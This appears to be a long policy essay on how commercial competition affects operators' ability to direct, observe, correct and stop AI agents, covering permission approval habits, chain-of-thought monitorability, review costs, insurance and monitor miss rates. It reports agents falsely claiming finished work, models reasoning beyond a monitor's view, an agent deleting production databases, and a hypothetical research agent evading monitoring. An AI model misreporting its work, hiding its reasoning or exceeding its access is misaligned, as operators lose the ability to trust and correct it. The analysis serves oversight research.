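Training can weaken control even if nobody cuts a safety budget. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. Suppose the score counts only finished tasks and the agent meets an ambiguous instruction. Training will favour guessing over stopping to ask, because a guess might be right three times in ten and asking scores nothing. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such a score, since finished tasks are easy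 to count and customers use them to compare products.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 41% often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. One would expect such claims from training that rewards finishing too heavily, but an agent might also report success because it cannot tell that its work is broken.

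Chatbot developers can also train for engagement. A chatbot rewarded when people return might learn to flatter them. That may be bad for the user, but if the developer runs the chatbot and wants return visits, the system is doing what its operator intended. Operator control weakens only if training also produces behavior that the developer did not want and can't easily remove.

### What a model writes down

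Many models work through a problem in a text called the chain of thought before they answer. Operators now often have one AI model monitor another's actions and reasoning, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at actions and answers.

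Written reasoning costs money. If a developer spends $10 to generate a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), a task that uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs ten cents in reasoning alone. Halving that reasoning would save $50 million over a billion tasks, and customers would get their answers sooner. OpenAI's researchers found that longer reasoning makes a model easier to supervise but more expensive to run, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*.

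In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several organisations warned that this way of observing models might not last, and asked developers to consider it when deciding how to build them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from the institute's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

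One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student six minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to plan without writing anything a monitor could read, though skill at maths might not carry over to planning.

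Whether a commercial decision caused Astra to reveal less of its reasoning is disputed. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI disputes the report. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's published test results, in which Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

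OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better can also reason better without writing out the steps, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

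Most of these causes are ordinary ways of making a better model, so a monopolist would probably use them too. Competition matters most when a developer can choose between a design that performs better and one whose reasoning people can read, because the only developer to choose the readable design would give its rivals an advantage. Astra may be an example of that choice if The Information is right, but if OpenAI is right, the reasoning became less readable without anyone choosing it.

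### Approving without looking

Coding agents usually ask before they run certain commands or change certain files. An operator can weaken this check by granting broad permissions in advance or by approving requests without reading them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle these requests. Their results, Anthropic's usage data and the survey by Wu and colleagues together describe this behavior in some detail.

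| What users do | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a permission request in Claude Code | 97% of requests | Anthropic, usage data |
| Start with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic, usage data |
| Often approve at least one kind of action without close review | 64% of programmers | Wu and colleagues, survey |
| Log or audit what the agent does | 20% of programmers | Wu and colleagues, survey |
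| Say they read requests carefully | 47.7% of practitioners | Salerno and colleagues, survey |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% of practitioners | Salerno and colleagues, survey |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% of practitioners | Salerno and colleagues, survey |

Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% is not alarming by itself. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they do refuse when a request looks worth reading. In the two surveys, volunteers described their own habits, and they may be less careful than they admit.

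Wu and colleagues looked for signs that programmers compensate in other ways for approving agents' actions without close review, and mostly did not find them. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. Programmers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and they used no more safeguards. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

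Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not learn much from it. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The reports do not show how often agents with the same freedom caused no trouble.

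A system can require fewer human approvals without becoming harder to control. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers blocked only six that it missed.

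Anthropic then made the checker's "auto mode" the default for most subscribers, so Claude Code no longer asks them about each action. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had no files of their own at risk, so the gap found in testing may be smaller in real work. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

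Auto mode probably protects most operators better than approving actions by hand did. It also makes them more dependent on the developer, because they now rely on its checker as well as its agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Automating permission checks has clear commercial appeal. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because its engineers had grown tired of permission requests and were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Cursor has made its automated checker the default for new users and says that only about 7% of chats are now interrupted. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode. These developers may be copying one another, or may have separately noticed that people stop reading repeated requests.

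Developers also encourage customers to delegate more. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy its models could handle and the autonomy users give them, and that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But they also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work.

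### What a cheaper rival does to the price

Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, show how competition can make human review hard to afford. Each rents out an AI agent that corrects payroll records and takes 600 actions an hour. Computing for each agent costs $100 an hour. A reviewer costs $50 an hour and can check 60 actions an hour. Alder checks every action, and Birch checks one in ten.

| | Alder | Birch |
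|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 10 | 1 |
| Total cost per hour | $600 | $150 |
| Harmful actions caught, if a reviewer spots 90% of those checked | 90% | 9% |

Suppose the service is worth $800 an hour to a customer. Before Birch enters the market, Alder can charge up to $800 and earn a profit of up to $200 an hour. If Birch then offers the service at its cost of $150, Alder can charge only $150 plus whatever its extra checking is worth to the customer.

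Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and costs the customer $2,000. The agent takes 0.06 such actions an hour on average, and Alder catches 81 percentage points more of them than Birch. Its extra checking therefore saves the customer about $97 an hour. Alder can charge at most $247 an hour, and at that price it loses $353 an hour if it keeps checking everything.

Full review would pay for itself only if a harmful action cost the customer more than about $9,300. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold would rise to about $61,000. Reviewers with no other work might be more alert than the testers, but they would also get tired.

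Cheaper computing makes Alder's problem worse. If computing falls to $50 an hour, Alder goes from costing 4 times as much as Birch to 5.5 times as much, because its reviewers still cost the same. If some of the harm falls on employees who go unpaid, the customer may also undervalue the checking that would prevent it.

The result changes if Alder can replace its reviewers with an automated checker. If the checker cost $20 an hour and caught 89% of harmful actions, Alder could offer nearly the same protection for $120, less than Birch charges. Price competition would then favour a good safeguard. Price competition makes expensive human review unaffordable, but it weakens the operator's control only where no cheaper safeguard works as well.

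### Skills and the off switch

People learn to check work partly by doing it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may stop noticing when something important is missing. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right. In flight-simulator studies, professional pilots followed faulty automated prompts or missed problems the system had not flagged. Their error rates were around 55%, even when they had the information they needed in front of them. The evidence for overtrust is stronger than the evidence that AI causes people to lose skills, which here rests mostly on analogy.

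One remedy is for workers to practice regularly without AI, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. If AI doubles a worker's output, spending one day in ten without it lowers total output by 5%. If AI multiplies output by ten, the loss is 9%, and it can never exceed 10%. A firm with thin margins might still skip the practice, especially if rivals could hire away the people it had trained.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that the number of competent reviewers can shrink before AI is ready to replace them. If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it.

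A system also becomes harder to stop when its operator loses the skills to work without it. Suppose a payroll company can pay $400,000 a year to keep staff who know the manual procedure. Switching off its AI agent for a week would cost $200,000 with those staff and $5 million without them. If the company expects to need the off switch one year in twenty, the staff save it an average of $240,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so it lets them go.

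Later the agent starts to behave strangely, and engineers estimate a 10% chance of an error that would cost $30 million. The expected cost of leaving it on is $3 million, less than the $5 million cost of stopping it, so they leave it on. If the company had kept its staff, the engineers would have switched the agent off. Both decisions make financial sense when the company makes them, but together they make stopping the agent too expensive.

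This dependence is harder to measure than approvals. Anthropic's economic researchers report that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They also report that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the proportion of projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures show heavy and growing use, but not how many people could still do the work without an agent.

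### Would a monopolist do the same?

| Decision | A monopolist that wants to cut costs | What rivals add |
|---|---|---|
| Test for less time | Gains revenue sooner, but loses no customers by waiting | A deadline that depends on someone else's release |
| Spend less computing power on safety | Tempted, especially if others bear the harm | The same chips could win or protect a lead |
| Reward finished tasks in training | Likely, because they are easy to score | Customers compare products by tasks finished |
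| Use reasoning that is harder to read | Likely, if it is cheaper or performs better | A developer that refuses alone falls behind |
| Widen permissions and cut approvals | Likely, because review costs wages and people tire of it | A cheaper firm limits what a careful firm can charge |
| Let checking skills decline | Likely, because practice costs output | Rivals can hire the people a firm has trained |
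| Drop the means of working without AI | Likely, if it rarely expects to need them | Rivals with no backup staff have lower costs |

A monopoly would not solve the problem, because a monopolist that wanted only profit would cut the reviewers too. Without Birch, Alder makes $200 an hour with full review. If it checked only one action in ten, the service would be worth $97 an hour less to the customer, so Alder could charge only $703. But its costs would fall to $150, and its profit would rise to $553.

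While Alder is a monopolist, it can give up $353 an hour in profit and stay in business, so cautious managers, or owners who care about the harm to others, can keep the reviewers. Once Birch enters the market, keeping them means Alder loses $353 an hour, and eventually its managers have to cut the reviewers or close. Competition therefore makes more difference to firms that would prefer to be careful than to those that would have cut the reviewers anyway.

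Competition between developers can also help operators. A payroll company that can switch to another developer's model depends less on any one developer and can stop using a model that misbehaves. But it still depends on AI if none of its staff can do the payroll by hand.

The 2026 data on approvals do not distinguish between these explanations, because none of the studies compares firms with many rivals to firms with few. The closest evidence is about pressure. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects how closely people oversee their agents. Wu and colleagues found that programmers who reported more problems with agents, or found supervising them more demanding, tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. But a deadline can come from a rival or from an impatient manager, and neither study shows which.

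### From one firm to the whole economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such incentives could deprive people of their influence over society as a whole, even if every AI system does what its operator asks. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these institutions need people. Companies need workers, whose wages let them buy what they want. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate and listen to them.

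If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and states would need people much less. People would also be less able to steer them deliberately. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage against those that hand control to AI. As the companies with strict oversight lost business to the others, human participation would decline even if most managers regretted it.

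"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through ownership or state payments, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities such as food and housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

One objection is that governments could tax AI companies and support their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a state living on AI profits, like one living on oil, has less reason to care what its citizens want. Judging by oil states, this is a danger but not inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil.

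The argument's weakest assumption is that human oversight will usually cost more than it is worth. In the example of Alder and Birch, whether it did depended on how costly mistakes were, how many reviewers caught and whether the customer paid for the mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues offer no measurements of this, but they suggest some that would help, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.

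Gradual disempowerment also differs from a loss of operator control. Most people could lose their jobs and their bargaining power even if every company could still direct, observe, correct and stop its own AI. The two overlap when managers hand over decisions that they can no longer judge or take back, as in passive loss of control.

This argument depends only partly on competition. Kulveit and colleagues give other reasons for firms to adopt AI: developers can copy it cheaply, it works without rest, and it is exempt from many of the taxes and rules that apply to human labour. These would also attract a monopolist. If one company replaced all its workers, they would still lose influence, though the company's owners might gain it. Competition mainly explains why a firm that wanted to keep people involved might be unable to.

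Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI development to natural selection. Selection requires that systems vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some systems spread more widely than others. AI products meet all three conditions. Suppose two coding agents start with the same amount of use. Use of the agent that asks permission less often then grows by 8% a month, while use of the other grows by 5%. The agent that asks less often will have 66% of the combined use after two years and 84% after five, even if neither developer changes its product and no customer switches.

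This argument explains how control could weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. But whether it weakens or strengthens depends on what customers reward. If they preferred agents that were easier to stop, the same process would spread those, much as farmers have bred livestock that are easier to handle. Selection can also happen inside a monopoly, if the company tries several versions of a product and keeps whichever people use most. Rival companies add more variation, and they can replace a company whose choices customers don't favor.

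In 2019 Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued that training is better at producing systems that improve what people can measure, such as reported profits or customer ratings, than at producing what people actually want. As AI does more of the work, he argued, the gap between the two grows and becomes harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano when they argue that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. A monopolist could also come to rely on such systems, since its measurements would be no better. Competition would make it harder to stop using them, because a company that did so would fall behind on the measures that investors see.

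Andrew Critch's "Production Web" scenario depends much more on rivals. Grey and Segerie (2025) include it among the future scenarios in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and describe races as worsening many other AI risks. In the scenario, companies automate their management step by step because automated companies make decisions and close deals faster. These companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can supply most of what they need without human workers or customers. Each may still be following its own instructions, but together they use up resources that people need. A company that slows down to let people understand its decisions loses business to the others, so even a board with full control of its own company can't change the direction of the whole web. A single owner who controlled all the companies could slow them down without losing business, provided that its managers still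 understood what the companies were doing.

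## Why might the market reward controllable systems?

Customers may pay more for a system they can control, because an agent that ignores instructions is a bad product. The race models leave out this reason for developers to take care, and it is the strongest objection to the claim that competition erodes control. If buyers punish poor control heavily enough, competition pushes developers to improve it.

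### What an error costs the buyer

Suppose an AI agent saves a payroll company $5 of staff time on each correction it makes, and a bad correction costs $2,000 to fix.

| Bad corrections | Average cost of errors, per correction | What the agent is worth, per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | $5.00 | $0 |
| 1 in 500 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 | $4.80 |
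| 1 in 20,000 | $0.10 | $4.90 |

A developer that cuts the error rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 can charge three times as much, so it has a reason to improve control even without regulation. But the reward shrinks as control improves. Halving an error rate of 1 in 10,000 adds only ten cents to the price, so the developer may reasonably stop at 1 in 10,000.

Buyers can also switch to another system, and Mills notes that some see open-weight models as a safer alternative to the leading developers' products. But switching helps only if the alternatives differ. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, expected the AI market to become less competitive and warned of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers sell nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. In such a market, too little competition would leave buyers with poor control.

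In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They think market forces will drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

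Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on how organisations come to trust a technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that unreliability had been a major barrier to building useful agents, which gave developers a commercial reason to fix it.

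They expect oversight to rely on methods such as monitoring that calls in a person only when something unusual happens, limits on access, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, rather than on people approving every action. They agree that reviewing every action becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor, as Alder's did. Claude Code's automated checker fits their prediction well.

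The evidence that trust grows gradually is more mixed. New Claude Code users already let the agent run without approvals in about a fifth of their sessions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS, as Salangsang (2026) recounts in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The agent had enough access to cause serious damage, however well it had performed until then.

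Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets are not always enough. Races to the bottom have been very common in other industries, they say, because companies could pass the costs of poor safety to others and buyers could not easily judge safety. They want regulation to fill such gaps. They also worry about a company so large that its failure does enormous damage before the market can punish it.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out their current position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They want many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

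None of this requires the market to reward control. A market is likely to undersupply resilience, because a company that pays for it protects many others who pay nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay by defenders of the "normal technology" view, warns that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience may have to take more extreme measures later.

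### When control improves performance

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue a text. If someone asks it to write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, it may produce a list of similar requests instead. Developers then train it further. In one common method, people or other AI models compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This further training makes the model both easier to direct and much more useful.

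Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment training with reducing harmful and biased outputs and call it "instrumental" in bringing language models to market. They think it is less effective against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. Suppose customers prefer the safer system, and this earns back a share b of what safety costs the developer. Its score then changes from c − s to c − (1 − b)s. The runner-up must now cut its safety by Δ/(1 − b) to overtake, and the most safety the leader can afford rises from Δ/e to

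Δ / (e(1 − b)).

In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, customers who repaid half the cost of safety would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If they repaid 60%, the leader could adopt complete safety. So customers could make competition much less dangerous without covering the whole cost of control.

The share b probably varies widely among the four abilities. It is high for directing a system, since customers notice at once when a model misunderstands them. It is probably lower for observing a system, because readable reasoning costs money on every task and most customers seldom read it. Buyers may place little value on a reliable way to stop an agent until they need it.

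### The race to the top

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that developers can make rivals more careful by competing on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described three ways he thinks this works: other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry, and its practices attract talented staff, which encourages rivals to match them.

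Amodei describes the hiring mechanism in the most detail. When a candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, quotes a 2024 version of this account in which the rival hears the same list of reasons five times, gets sick of it, and soon has a team doing the same thing.

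Competition for researchers could reward developers for making controllable systems even where customers have little influence. Good AI researchers are scarce, and those who have worked at two developers can compare how each tests and supervises its models. Corrigan notes that companies may gain less from an innovation when rivals can easily copy it, and a published safety method is very easy to copy. Publishing it could still help the developer hire researchers.

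The evidence is thin, however. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of such practices, but he does not name a practice or a rival that copied it, or say how often this happened. A rival might have adopted a practice anyway because its models had become more dangerous or a regulator had asked for it. To test whether competition for recruits was the reason, one could compare how quickly rivals adopted the practices that candidates mentioned with how quickly they adopted others.

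Money may also have influenced the candidates' choice. Fore reports that the average employee's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $40 million at the price of its November share sale. Someone who joined partly for the money might prefer to give safety as the reason when turning down another company's recruiter.

Another of Amodei's arguments is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market rewards caution. In October he answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. The list is evidence that caution has commercial costs, although the rewards may come later through staff and reputation.

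But those safeguards are a poor test of demand for operator control. They protect the public from a model's users, and they can reduce a user's control, as when a model refuses a biologist's legitimate question. A customer who dislikes such refusals may still pay extra for an agent that follows instructions and stops when told to.

Amodei has a large interest in the argument. Anthropic reached a market value of $1.35 trillion after the share sale, and Fore puts Amodei's wealth above $25 billion. The race to the top also justifies staying at the front of the field, since Amodei says it works best for the leading company. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions and that his proposals for regulating the industry all benefit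 Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's October filing for its share sale plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would probably advertise that willingness if investors valued it, although lawyers may simply have wanted to avoid promises. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he now also asks for legislation to slow the race.

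### Failures that buyers rarely see

Suppose two agents each do 60,000 tasks a year per customer. The first makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 tasks and the second once in a million. If a disaster costs $2 million, the first agent's mistakes cost each customer $1.2 million a year on average, and the second's cost $120,000. The safer agent is therefore worth over $1 million a year more to each customer.

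But after a year, about 55% of the first agent's customers have had no disaster, compared with 94% of the second's. Most buyers of the first agent have no reason from their own experience to switch, and if it is $100,000 cheaper, they may think they got a bargain. A developer with 1,000 customers has much better evidence, since it can expect about 600 disasters a year with the first agent and 60 with the second, but it has little reason to publish the higher figure.

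Customers could find out which systems are controllable by pooling their experience, for instance through public incident reports. They would have to pool it quickly, because developers keep replacing their models. A year of records about one model is weaker evidence about its successor, so customers would have to judge the developer's general record instead.

Tasks that are hard to check create a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A buyer can see whether a payroll total is right, but may not know for years whether an agent's advice on company strategy was good.

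### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes others, which gives it an incentive to prevent that harm. Insurance can strengthen that incentive. An insurer receives claims from many customers, so it can see rare failures that no single customer can, and it can charge less to companies with good controls.

Whether this works depends on the details of the insurance policy. Suppose a payroll company has a 1% chance each year of an AI accident that costs $50 million, most of it owed to the employees and businesses it harms. Better logging, permission limits and backups would cut the chance to 0.2% and cost $250,000 a year. They would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth buying. Ignoring deductibles, the company's own saving is as follows.

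| The company's position | Its yearly saving from better controls | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, at a lower price if it has good controls | $400,000 | Yes |
| Insured, at the same price either way | $0 | No |
| Uninsured, and able to pay the full $50 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $10 million to lose | $80,000 | No |
| Uninsured, but believes it has cover | $0, as far as it knows | No |

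In 2026 the insurance market looked more like the lower rows of the table than the top one. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard, where policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that insurers had not yet settled whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker or who is liable for what it does. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

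Exclusions do not necessarily weaken the incentive for control. A solvent company that knows it has no cover has a strong reason to be careful, but many companies do not know. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so she has an interest in describing a gap. But the need for such evidence also suggests that insurers do not yet reward good controls because they cannot tell which ones work. Hinton reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

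Courts also have difficulty establishing what caused a harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor list this uncertainty among the limits of liability. For example, after a database disappears, the customer may blame the model, the developer may blame the permissions the customer gave the model, and both may be partly right.

Liability also cannot take more from a company than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1.35 trillion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.35 billion, so more than 86% of the expected harm falls on other people. This is the hazard externality again, and it is largest for the worst outcomes. After human extinction, no court would be left to award damages. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as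 Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, because the filing is written for people buying shares, and harm to outsiders matters to them mainly if it leads to a lawsuit, a new law or lost customers.

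### Inside the developer's company

Customers have even less influence over a model that a developer uses only in-house, because they can't reward good control by buying the model. The developer has its own reasons to want control, since an agent that ruins experiments or leaks secrets is expensive. But if an agent escapes its control and harms outsiders, the developer suffers only part of the damage. It may also accept more risk when the model is speeding up research that could help it beat its competitors.

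Staff can see some of this, so Amodei's hiring mechanism might address a problem that customers cannot. Outside evaluators might see it too, and Anthropic has begun giving some of them continuing access similar to an employee's. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement, because they would either depend on the industry's money or earn so much less than the people they watch that they would eventually apply for jobs at the AI companies.

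### When competition improves control

The case that the market will reward controllable systems is strongest when buyers can see how controllable a system is, when they buy often enough to act on what they see, when the companies making the decisions bear the losses, and when small failures give those companies time to learn before a large one. Failures of the same technology can differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

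| Failure | Visible to buyers? | Repeated purchases? | Who bears the loss? | Time to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes wrong payroll corrections | Yes, within weeks | Yes | Mostly the payroll company | Yes, from many small errors |
| An agent deletes a live database | Rarely, until it happens | Yes | The company and its customers | Some, if companies share reports |
| An agent breaks into an outsider's computers | Often not | Yes | The outsider, unless a court makes someone else pay | Some, if the outsider notices |
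| A developer's internal research agent evades monitoring | No | No outside buyer | Possibly everyone | Only if the developer notices |

Competition is likely to improve control in the first row, and probably already does. In the last row, a developer has to rely on its own caution, its staff or outside rules. A developer could therefore sell agents that become steadily easier to direct while taking growing risks with the models it does not release.

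The "normal technology" view and its critics disagree most about the condition on time. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden jump in AI's power, and expect organisations to learn from failures as they adopt AI in increasingly important work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI cannot do. If that happens quickly, a developer's experience with payroll agents may help little in controlling the new models, and customers will not have had time to find out which developer is more careful.

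## What would count as evidence for or against the claim?

Both sides of this argument can explain almost any single incident. When an AI agent deletes a database, someone who expects a race to the bottom can blame a rushed release, while someone who trusts the market can reply that customers will leave until the developer does better. To test the two views, researchers need to measure outcomes that the two sides predict differently, and to measure each step from competition to loss of control separately.

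### Measuring control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control has no agreed scale. But a researcher can measure each of the four abilities separately.

| Ability | Measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Violations of the operator's limits per hour of agent work | A better monitor finds more violations |
| Observe | Share of actions that software or a person checks | A checker can look and still miss the problem |
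| Correct | Share of known faults that stay fixed | A fault may return in a form that is harder to spot |
| Stop | Time from a violation until someone ends it | A good average can hide a few very slow cases |

The share of actions checked depends heavily on whether AI monitors or people do the checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have published about the agents they use in-house. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million.

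The rate at which bad actions get past every check matters more than that figure. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, as American airport security does when it projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Suppose a developer plants 200 flaws in its agents' work. The monitor flags 170, but reviewers approve 10 of those, and engineers happen to notice 6 of the 30 that the monitor missed. In all, 34 flaws get past every check, a miss rate of 17%.

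Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checkers in this way. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers. A good result on such a test would probably overstate normal performance, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Counts of detected violations can rank developers in the wrong order if the miss rate is unknown. Suppose one developer finds 83 violations in 100,000 hours of agent work and misses 17% of all violations, while another finds 60 in the same number of hours but misses 60%. The first had about 100 violations and the second about 150, so the first has better control even though it found more violations.

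OpenAI has published numbers that come fairly close to a violation rate. According to IT Brief Australia, its monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. If there were 30 million runs, that is one alert per 30,000. But many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. Runs can also last anywhere from a minute to a day, so violations per hour would be more informative.

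OpenAI also says that the monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately. How reassuring this is depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of all violations would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

Pistillo and colleagues divide the time it takes to stop a violation into three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

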